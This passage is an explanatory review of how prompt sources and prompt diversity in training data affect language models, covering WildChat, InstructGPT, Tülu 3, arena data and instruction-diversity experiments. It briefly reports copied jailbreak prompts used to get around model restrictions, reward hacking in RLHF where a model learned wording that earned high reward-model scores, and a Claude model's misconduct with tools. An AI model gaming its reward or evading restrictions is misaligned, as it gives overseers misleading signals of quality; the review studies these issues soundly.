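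The filter probably exaggerates the repetition. It removes every copy of a template instead of keeping one, and it can remove an unusual request because it opens with a stock phrase. The limit of 100 is also stricter for a larger collection. A phrase that occurs once in every 7,000 conversations would pass in the original's English portion, where it would appear about 68 times, but fail in the extension's, where it would appear about 145 times. So 247,830 is not a count of the distinct prompts.

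Even so, the number of prompts in a log is a poor measure of its diversity. Suppose ten templates make up 75% of a million prompts, in equal shares, and the other 250,000 prompts are all different. By a simple count, the log has 250,010 kinds of prompt. A common measure that also accounts for evenness is 1 / Σp², where p is each kind's share of the total. It gives about 18 here, the same as for a log with 18 equally common kinds. A developer could recover most of the lost diversity by keeping only a few prompts from each template, but that would leave only about 250,000 prompts.

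Users also repeat one another's prompts. Zhao and colleagues found seven popular "jailbreak" prompts, which users copy from the internet to get around a model's restrictions. Users sent the most common one 3,903 times, from only 211 addresses. In *Large Language Model Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the most frequent five-word sequences in ShareGPT included "please write in English language", which looks like part of a shared template.

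Whether repetition is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Programs send deployed models many templated prompts, so a training set that matched deployment would also contain many of them. But WildChat's templates come from a few people using a free service, and there is little reason to think that paying customers' programs send the same ones.

### Whether people change how they prompt

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users over six months and found that individuals changed very little. Their sentences grew by 6 to 10%, and the range of things they used Copilot for narrowed by roughly 10 to 30%. This matters because training data from beginners would gradually go out of date if people learned to write better prompts with practice.

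Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mostly because new users behaved differently as soon as they joined. Across the group, simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. People who became frequent users were also different when they started. The gap between frequent and occasional users was about ten times the change within individuals.

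Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied wording rather than subject matter in 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They found that people settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within their first handful of conversations. Phrases from those early conversations were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur later. People who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started trying new phrasings again, so the habits are not completely fixed. The evidence is somewhat weak because Zhu and colleagues had to treat each internet address as one person.

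Other studies found that users changed more. *Show or Tell*, by the same researchers, found that long-term users shifted from bare requests towards requests with context. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that, over time, people's exchanges with ChatGPT became more social and users took up the model's suggestions about four times as often. These findings can all be true, since someone can keep the same phrasing and few purposes while giving more background and treating the model more like a companion.

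Because people tend to keep their prompting habits, developers have a reason to collect prompts from many people. A thousand prompts from one person will probably vary less in wording than one prompt from each of a thousand people. New users also bring their own habits, so the distribution of prompts in deployment can shift as the user base grows, even if no existing user's habits change.

### What users leave out

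A log contains what people typed, which may not be what they wanted. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people to judge whether users had completed their tasks, and the two agreed on only 62% of conversations. A user may stop typing because they got a good answer or because they gave up. A log also omits facts that the user forgot to mention or didn't know were important.

An experiment can measure such omissions if the researchers decide beforehand what each user knows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Doctors had prepared ten scenarios, including one about a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to name possible causes of the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from staying at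 home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

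Part of the gap came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the relevant details. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more. The success rate therefore fell by perhaps 25 points because of what happened in the conversation, and by at least another 30 because participants didn't take the right condition from the model's replies. The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

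The participants were acting out a description. Real patients know their own symptoms better, though they may also be frightened or embarrassed. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the size of the gap may have changed. Its cause, however, is common to most academic items. The writer of a test question decides which facts matter and includes them, while a person who needs advice often can't tell which facts matter. To handle such a person's prompts, a model has to learn to ask questions and to make its main point hard to miss. Test items that already include the relevant facts give it little practice at either.

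### Who is missing from the logs

None of the public logs is a random sample of AI use. WildChat leaves out everyone who declined to share their conversations, and perhaps also the more private conversations of those who agreed. The usual public release of WildChat-4.8M also omits 1.54 million conversations flagged as toxic (about a third of the total), including some that a safety team would particularly want to see.

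Company samples also have gaps. OpenAI's study covered consumer use of ChatGPT, and the Stanford researchers' sample came from consumer accounts on Claude's website, after Anthropic had removed up to 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Neither sample shows what people type into an assistant that a bank or hospital runs with its own system prompt. Outsiders also largely have to trust the companies' figures. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, reports on the AI Observatory, which pools conversations people have agreed to share so that researchers have an independent source. In August 2026 it had 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. By comparison, ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week a year earlier.

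## Training on academic tasks compared with training on users' prompts

Users' requests look very different from academic test items, but a model trained on academic tasks might still serve users well. It might learn to follow instructions in general by practising on film reviews and exam passages, and then be able to write a letter to a landlord without having seen one. Researchers had some reason to hope for this in 2021, and OpenAI tested it the following year.

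### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built the FLAN collection from 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 task clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. One template might ask whether a film review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a review. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers.

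The researchers fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters several times, each time leaving out the cluster of tasks they planned to test. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The skill transferred, but only from academic tasks to other academic tasks. Fine-tuning was less useful when the model only had to finish a sentence or resolve a pronoun, helping on three of seven such datasets.

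T0, another collection from 2021, follows the same plan with different datasets and a different style of instruction.

### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about a million examples from each collection. They then tested the two models on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. Labelers had sorted a large set of these prompts by use:

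| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, adverts, emails) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

The supervised baseline was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on labelers' demonstrations. Labelers compared its answers with another model's and chose the better one.

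| Model | How often labelers preferred it to the baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8% |

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Training on the academic collections still helped, since the FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

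Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that researchers design public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, against 57% for generation and brainstorming. The second is that public datasets rarely contain a wide variety of the inputs users care about. The experiment can't separate the effect of the mismatch in tasks from the effect of low diversity. Ouyang and colleagues also thought that academic tasks were worth learning, and that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

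### How much the comparison shows

The difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap between InstructGPT's 73% and FLAN's 30%, because InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised baseline, which was not, is fairer to compare with the academic models. It still won about 70% of its comparisons with FLAN and 73% with T0, so there was a large gap before any reinforcement learning.

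But customers had sent only 1,430 (11%) of the baseline's 12,725 training prompts. Labelers wrote the rest, basing some on uses that customers had described when they applied for access and others on whatever task came to mind. The supervised comparison is therefore better evidence against relying on academic tasks than for using real users' prompts. The evidence against academic tasks is fairly strong, because the FLAN model trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as the baseline.

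Customers' prompts were the majority only in the later stages of InstructGPT's training, where they made up 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Since most of the customers' prompts were introduced at the same time as reinforcement learning, the results don't show how much each contributed.

The responses differed too. Many answers in FLAN are a single label or a short phrase, and a model that has learnt to write "negative" may give a curt reply to a request for a story. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because half of the labelers' answers to their own prompts were no more than 18 tokens long. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the responses, a researcher could have one model answer both academic and user prompts, and train on each set of answers. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) describes the reverse design. It keeps WildChat's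 prompts and collects new responses to them, so any difference between the trained models must come from the responses.

The test also favoured OpenAI's own data. Its prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training, but they used the same service as those who had, and OpenAI's labelers both wrote demonstrations and judged answers. New labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few people's taste.

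On academic tests, the advantage could go the other way. With no examples to follow, GPT-3 scored 64.3 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, but only 43.7 after reinforcement learning on customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues raised the score to 59.9 by mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage. Models trained each way did well on tests that resembled their training. The API result matters more to a developer because it came from a sample of what paying customers wanted.

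### Removing users' prompts from a mixed training set

Later open recipes combined the two kinds of data. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes one with about 939,000 prompts in its supervised stage, including 100,000 from WildChat and almost 90,000 from a later version of FLAN. The Tülu team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the full mix, then repeated the training with one group of data left out.

| Training mix | Average of 12 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | Safety |
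|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Without persona prompts | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |

In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with a reference model's answers. IFEval checks whether answers obey constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. The persona prompts are exercises that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of many imaginary people.

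Removing WildChat lowered the average score by 1.2 points. Five runs of the full recipe with different random seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drop is probably real, though a change as small as the 0.4 points on GSM8K may be noise. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by two-fifths. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain this, because there were nearly three times as many persona prompts as WildChat prompts, and removing them raised the AlpacaEval score slightly.

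Safety improved without WildChat, possibly because the safety examples then made up a larger share of the mix. The team did not remove the FLAN prompts in this experiment, so there is no comparable figure for the academic data.

How much WildChat seems to matter depends on how a developer weights the tests. The simple average gives open-ended requests one-twelfth of the weight, and removing the persona prompts lowers it more than removing WildChat does (1.5 points against 1.2). If a developer gave AlpacaEval half the weight because most users want help with writing, removing WildChat would lower the average by about 2.9 points, and removing the persona prompts would lower it by only about 0.3. Any average over tests reflects a particular mix of prompts, which may be a poor match for the prompts a model receives in deployment.

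There are two reasons for caution about the AlpacaEval result. GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers in this mix, and the judge was also a GPT-4 model, which may have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own. The table also covers the model only after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning later raised the full model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5, a much bigger change than the 4.9 points lost without WildChat. Preference tuning might have made up for the missing prompts, especially as that stage included 100,000 WildChat prompts.

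Newer training recipes still include users' prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model from the same institute, with a chat version trained on a mix called Dolci Instruct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused most of that recipe and reproduced its list of data sources. WildChat supplies 302,406 of about 2.1 million supervised examples, or 14%, compared with 11% in Tülu 3. It also supplies about a fifth of the 150,000 preference pairs. Another 227,579 supervised examples teach tool use, which WildChat's ordinary chats could not do. These shares show what developers chose to include, which is weaker evidence than testing the effect of removing the data.

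### Adding prompts from a public arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies care a great deal about. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined whether developers with more arena data could use it to climb the ranking.

The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of arena data. The rest came from a private mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

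| Share of arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and the first 30% of arena data accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gain. A developer could therefore get most of the gain while still using other data for most of the training.

In their main discussion, Singh and colleagues write that MMLU performance slightly declined and that the gains on ArenaHard "do not translate to broader generalization", but in an appendix they describe the three MMLU scores as very similar. The appendix's description seems more accurate, because the model trained on the most arena data scored higher than the one trained on 30%, and with a single training run for each mix, the differences may well be chance.

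MMLU is also a poor test of whether the gains were narrow. A model could become much better at helping people plan a wedding or repair a spreadsheet without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. A set of real requests from outside the arena would have been a better test.

*Arena Learning* (2024) offers some evidence that arena-style training doesn't have to be narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of academic tests rose from 57.75 to 68.08 after several rounds of training on data from simulated arena battles. The procedure selected examples that were difficult for the model and took its training data from battles between models, so the improvement may come as much from the selection and the answers as from the prompts.

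Some of the researchers on *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which competes in the arena, and they disclose that their experience with it prompted the study. Their interpretation therefore deserves a close look, though the measured scores are clear enough.

### Preparing for use and fitting a test

If the tenants' charity trains a model on last year's conversations and tests it on this year's conversations with new tenants, the test is fair because it samples the work the model has to do. A higher score means that more tenants get a good answer. OpenAI's use of API prompts was similar, at least for its API customers.

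The same procedure is more doubtful when the test is used to represent people other than its own users. Singh and colleagues point out that developers are overrepresented among arena users and that the site limits the length of prompts. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. Training on arena prompts prepares a model well for arena users, but a company that presents the resulting ranking as evidence about office workers or schoolchildren will overstate how well the model is prepared for them.

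Repeated prompts make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the arena's prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A model can do well on repeated prompts by memorizing good answers, which helps little with new prompts.

More of the ArenaHard gain probably came from practice on similar requests, or from learning the style of answer that arena voters and GPT-4o prefer, than from memorizing test prompts. If 9% of the test prompts had close copies in the training data, and the model went from winning 23.5% of those to winning all of them, its overall score would rise by about 7 points, but it actually rose by 26. The overlap could be greater than 9% if the training data covered many months, but it would have to be about a third of the test to account for the whole gain.

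Developers can guard against copied test items fairly easily. The Tülu team searched for shared eight-token sequences and removed prompts that overlapped with its tests, including 5.4% of its WildChat data. Training prompts that resemble a test without copying it are harder to deal with. Some of Tülu 3's persona prompts cover the 25 types of constraint defined in IFEval, and removing the persona data cut the IFEval score by 19 points, the largest drop on any test in the experiment.

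Practice at obeying constraints is useful in itself, because Ouyang and colleagues' labelers found explicit constraints in about a quarter of the prompts used to train their reward model. But a model that has practised only IFEval's 25 types might still fail when a user asks for a speech short enough to give between courses at a dinner. A developer can check by testing the model on constraints that nobody looked at when writing the training prompts.

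The same check works for users' prompts in general. If a model trained on arena data also improves on requests from WildChat, or on a bank's conversations with its customers, it has learnt something that those users need. Training on WildChat conversations improved Tülu 3's answers to AlpacaEval's requests, which were collected separately. This is modest evidence of such learning, although GPT-4 judged the answers, so the model may only have become more like GPT-4 rather than more helpful.

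## Experiments that vary the number and variety of prompts

Researchers isolate the effect of variety by fixing the number of training examples and changing how many kinds of prompt those examples cover. Comparing existing collections such as FLAN and WildChat can't isolate this effect. The best-controlled experiments use artificial tasks, where the kinds of prompt are easy to count.

### Rewriting strings of letters

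In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to apply a replacement rule to a text. Given the rule "iss → art" and the text "mississippi", the right answer is "martissippi", because the rule replaces only the first match. The rule plays the role of an instruction such as "translate this into French", and the text plays the role of the material the user pastes in.

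The models were small and trained from scratch, so they could not have learned rewriting from pretraining. Each model trained on about a million examples, divided evenly among its rules, so a model with 100 rules saw 10,000 examples of each, and one with 100,000 rules saw ten of each. The researchers then tested every model on 100,000 examples with new rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new rules, however many examples they had of each. At around 400 rules, accuracy rose abruptly. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always succeeded, even when each rule appeared only a few times.

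Zhang and colleagues do not explain why this happens. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on 200 rules can memorise 200 separate operations and use each rule only as a label for its operation. The model then answers perfectly in training but cannot apply a rule it has not seen. With thousands of rules, memorising every operation is harder than learning to interpret the rules.

In a second version, some rules didn't match the text, and the model had to return the text unchanged. For example, a rule that replaces "iss" doesn't apply to "Canada". Models trained on few rules copied every text, even when the rule matched. If half the test texts had needed no change, these models would have scored 50% without having learned to rewrite. As in the first version, models began to succeed on texts that did need changing once they were trained on around 400 rules.

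### Different kinds of rule and text

The models needed a variety of rules as well as a large number of them. The researchers also trained models on just one family of rules at a time: repeated letters (such as "aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns ("abccbaabc"). These models could apply new rules from the same family, but they scored zero on less regular rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help. Models trained on all three families began to handle unrestricted rules, though 500 rules were still too few and 5,000 worked well.

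The texts also affected the results. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton varied how many times the pattern occurred in each training text, then tested the models on texts with one to 20 occurrences.

| Occurrences in each training text | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% | 73% |
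| A mix of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With varied texts, 500 rules gave better results than 1,000 rules with texts that each had only one occurrence. The threshold of 400 is therefore specific to one set-up, and it would be a mistake to expect the same number in language models. A developer who collects thousands of different instructions but pairs them all with short, tidy passages may gain much less than they would expect from that many instructions.

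Some kinds of request are also much more common than others in real use. Zhang and colleagues found that uneven numbers of examples per rule hurt models trained on 1,000 rules but made little difference with 10,000 or more. They suggest that rules making up less than 0.1% of the examples hardly affected the model. That can't be the whole explanation, since 0.1% of a million examples is still 1,000, and other models learned from ten examples per rule. Perhaps a few very common rules again led models to memorise. The result is mildly encouraging for developers who train on usage logs full of templates, provided that the logs also contain enough different rare requests.

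### From strings to code and general instructions

Most pretrained models can already replace one word with another, so the researchers used a harder task. They asked Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, "the cat slept" becomes "the eph slept". All training sets had 40,000 examples. When trained on few distinct instructions, the model again succeeded only when there was nothing to replace, but it learned the task when trained on more.

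A follow-up, *ONLY-IF* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and Charton, applied the idea to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter programming model, on 20,000 coding examples, then replaced some with general instructions from Alpaca. The scores are averages over two sets of programming problems, each marked with its original tests and with stricter ones.

| General examples out of 20,000 | Average coding score |
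|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding data with general prompts, most of them unrelated to code, improved the model's coding. It did slightly better than a model trained on 75,000 coding examples, which scored 66.4. When a quarter of the data was general, nearly all the gain disappeared.

The differences are small, and almost all of the improvement came from HumanEval, a set of 164 problems on which the model solved about ten more than before. A second programming model, CodeQwen, also improved on both problem sets with 2,000 general examples, so the effect is probably real. It is much less certain how large the effect is and whether a tenth is the best share.

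Zhang and colleagues then took UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and added prompts from OpenOrca, a broader collection. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on many benchmarks, including IFEval.

| Training data | All tests | Instruction following | All tests except instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
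| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |

On the overall average, 20,000 mixed examples beat 80,000 narrow ones, and the researchers conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. The last column, which excludes instruction following, supports a weaker conclusion, because there the larger narrow set scores more than two points higher. Three times as much extra mathematics and code did not improve the model's ability to obey constraints, while 10,000 broader prompts raised that score by nearly 19 points. Variety was therefore decisive for instruction following, which the narrow set didn't exercise, but quantity still helped with the skills that set covered.

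The answers in the mixed set also had a different style, which may account for some of the improvement. The string experiments don't have this problem because each rule has only one right answer.

### Agent tasks with unfamiliar tools

Variety might matter more for agents, because tools can differ in many ways. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built training tasks from 373 real tools, some general (for searching, browsing and running code) and some specialised (for finance, medicine, biology and academic research). Each task had its own set of 15 to 50 tools.

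One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 12,000 examples from one to four specialised domains. For comparison, it fine-tuned the same model on 12,000 to 48,000 research questions that always came with the same two tools, search and browse. The tests reported here cover financial analysis, hospital records, software repair, and Toolathlon, which has 604 tools from 32 applications. All of them use tools that appear in neither training set.

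| Training examples | Finance | Hospital records | Software repair | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 38.4 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| 12,000, search and browse only | 5.5 | 22.9 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 48,000, search and browse only | 4.7 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| 12,000, one domain (average of four sets) | 10.5 | 42.0 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| 12,000, four domains | 18.0 | 47.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 |

After fine-tuning on the 48,000 narrow examples, the model did worse on three of the four tests than it had with no fine-tuning. It had adapted to searching and browsing, and apparently lost some of its ability to do anything else. On tests that needed only general search tools, the narrow set worked nearly as well as the broad one. Both sets led to a score of 50.1 on one of these tests, for example, and on another the narrow set led to 12.6 and the broad set to 13.4.

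The narrow and broad sets differ in types of task as well as tools, so a fairer test of variety compares training on one domain with training on four, using 12,000 examples each. The four-domain set beats the average single-domain set on every test, though by very little on software repair. Some of this advantage comes from including a domain that suits the test, rather than from variety itself. Training on medicine alone gave 47.1 on hospital records, almost as much as training on all four domains, and training on academic research alone gave 14.2 on software repair, more than training on all four. On finance, however, the four-domain set beat every single-domain set, including the finance one. A developer who knew which tools were coming could sometimes do equally well with one well-chosen domain, but training on all four was safer for a developer who didn't know.

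The runs may have differed less in how much data they used than the dataset sizes suggest. Every run lasted 300 steps with a batch size of 64. If a batch contained 64 examples, each run processed only 19,200, less than half of the 48,000-example set. The experiment would then show that extra narrow examples don't help within a fixed amount of training, which is less surprising than finding that they don't help at all.

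More data still helped when it was varied. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 48,000 examples from the four domains. Its finance score rose from 18.0 to 27.0, and its scores on the other three tests rose by less.

### Reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem

These experiments suggest that a model needs a wide variety of prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single training prompt in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

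"Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" reports experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics. The model was rewarded for correct final answers. Training on one geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. The average across six mathematics tests was 35.7% after training on one problem and 35.9% after training on 1,209.

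Training on another problem worked nearly as well, raising the MATH500 score to 72.8%. The task is to find the wind speed, given that the pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. The model already gave 12.7 in 58% of attempts before training. The score rose even though the answer key had 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

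A single prompt provides more variety in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the model writes its own responses. In this experiment, the model made 1,024 attempts at the same problem in every training step. It was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but it kept improving at other problems for over a thousand steps. After more than a million attempts, its written solutions to the sail problem had degenerated into a jumble of several languages with the correct calculation mixed in, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

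Much of the gain came from formatting. The marking program reads the final answer from a "boxed" command, which the untrained model used in only 60% of its MATH500 answers. The model also often repeated itself until it ran out of space. To measure the effect of formatting, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem again, but rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. The MATH500 score rose by 29.4 points to 65.4%. The original training on the sail problem had added 36.8 points, so formatting accounted for about four-fifths of that gain. It accounted for about two-thirds of the gain on the six-test average.

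The remaining 7.4 points on MATH500 are still a substantial gain from training on one problem. The gain from the full set of 1,209 problems owed just as much to formatting. The model scored 65.0% when the researchers rewarded readable answers and 73.6% when they rewarded correct ones. One problem and 1,209 problems therefore produced similar scores partly because both taught the model to format its answers readably.

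Results on other models were less consistent. The table shows averages across the six tests for the sail problem and the full set, and also for 16 problems on three of the models.

| Model | Before training | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from 1 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | – | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
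| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 59% |

The headline result comes from the model with the most favourable results. Two of the other models scored five to seven points lower when trained on one problem than when trained on the full set. Training on sixteen problems, still a very small number, closed most of that gap. The researchers also used the test scores to choose the best checkpoint from each training run, so the figures for all the trained models are probably a little high.

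### Two chosen problems

In a single group of attempts, a problem that the model always solves or always fails teaches it nothing. The usual algorithm takes several attempts at one problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If it solves the problem in seven attempts out of eight, each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure has −2.65. If all eight attempts have the same result, the model has no difference to learn from.

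In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to choose two problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one that the model rarely solved and one that it rarely failed. They also changed the rewards to penalize wrong answers. They measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Test and training set | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
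| MATH500, untrained | 45.8 | 82.6 | 94.3 |
| MATH500, 2 problems | 65.6 | 89.9 | 95.5 |
| MATH500, 1,209 problems | 76.2 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2025, untrained | 4.9 | 21.5 | 37.6 |
| AIME 2025, 2 problems | 5.1 | 22.2 | 41.6 |
| AIME 2025, 1,209 problems | 10.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |

On MATH500, the model trained on two problems beat the one trained on 1,209 when given eight or more attempts. With one attempt, it fell well behind, and on AIME 2025, a harder competition, it hardly improved on the untrained model. Chatbot users usually read one answer, so the one-attempt results in the first column are the relevant ones for most of them. The other columns matter when a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one.

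Before training, the model could solve 94% of the MATH500 problems if it had 64 tries. Training on 1,209 problems made it much more likely to succeed on the first try but didn't increase the number it could eventually solve.

### Five million more prompts in RLHF

Extra prompts can fail to improve a model when the feedback comes from a reward model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million new prompts to an initial set of one million, and the model's overall score did not improve.

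For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the language model's response higher than a reference answer. When people read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference answers. The language model had learned patterns of wording that earned high scores, a problem known as reward hacking.

They next kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, about 500,000, and added those to the original million. On a model of about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

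This experiment is better evidence about the number of prompts than about their variety, because the new prompts were mainly for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, which the original million already covered. How long scores kept rising also depended on the feedback. They rose throughout training when a program checked the answers, until about step 2,800 when the reward model could compare a response with a known correct answer, and until about step 2,100 when it could compare the response only with another model's best attempt. If a developer's reward model can't tell a good poem from one that only seems good, training on a million more requests for poems will mostly teach the language model to exploit that weakness.

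### Drawing out an ability and teaching when to use it

One proposed way to reconcile these findings is that a few prompts can draw out an ability the model already has, but teaching it when a behaviour applies takes many prompts.

The mathematics results fit the first half well. The model could already do most of the sail problem, and a larger model in the same family could solve nearly all of MATH500 given enough tries. Wang and colleagues also put the sail problem and a worked solution in the 7-billion-parameter model's prompt, without any training. An example in a prompt can't have taught the model much mathematics, but its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, most of the way to the 79.2% it reached after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

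The best evidence for the second half is the version of the string task in which some rules don't match. Models had to learn when to change a text and when to leave it alone, but those trained on few rules learned to leave every text unchanged. Safety training seems to follow the same pattern. A 2026 paper found that safety training was weaker with fewer distinct prompts, and Kutasov and colleagues trace a Claude model's misconduct with tools to safety training that was almost all chat.

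Other results fit this account less well. Zhang and colleagues believed that Llama 2 could already replace words and shift letters, yet it needed many different instructions before it would do both together. If they were right, drawing out existing abilities took a lot of variety. The distilled DeepSeek model was the best of the five at mathematics before training, so it should have needed the fewest prompts, but training on one problem gave it the smallest share of the full gain. Perhaps it already formatted its answers well, and only the harder improvements were left.

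The agent results suggest that variety was useful partly because it protected abilities that the model already had. Qwen3-8B could do some work with hospital records before fine-tuning, and narrow training made it worse at this. Reinforcement learning on one problem didn't do this kind of damage in the one check that Wang and colleagues made outside mathematics. After training on the geometry problem, their model's score on a set of easy science questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%.

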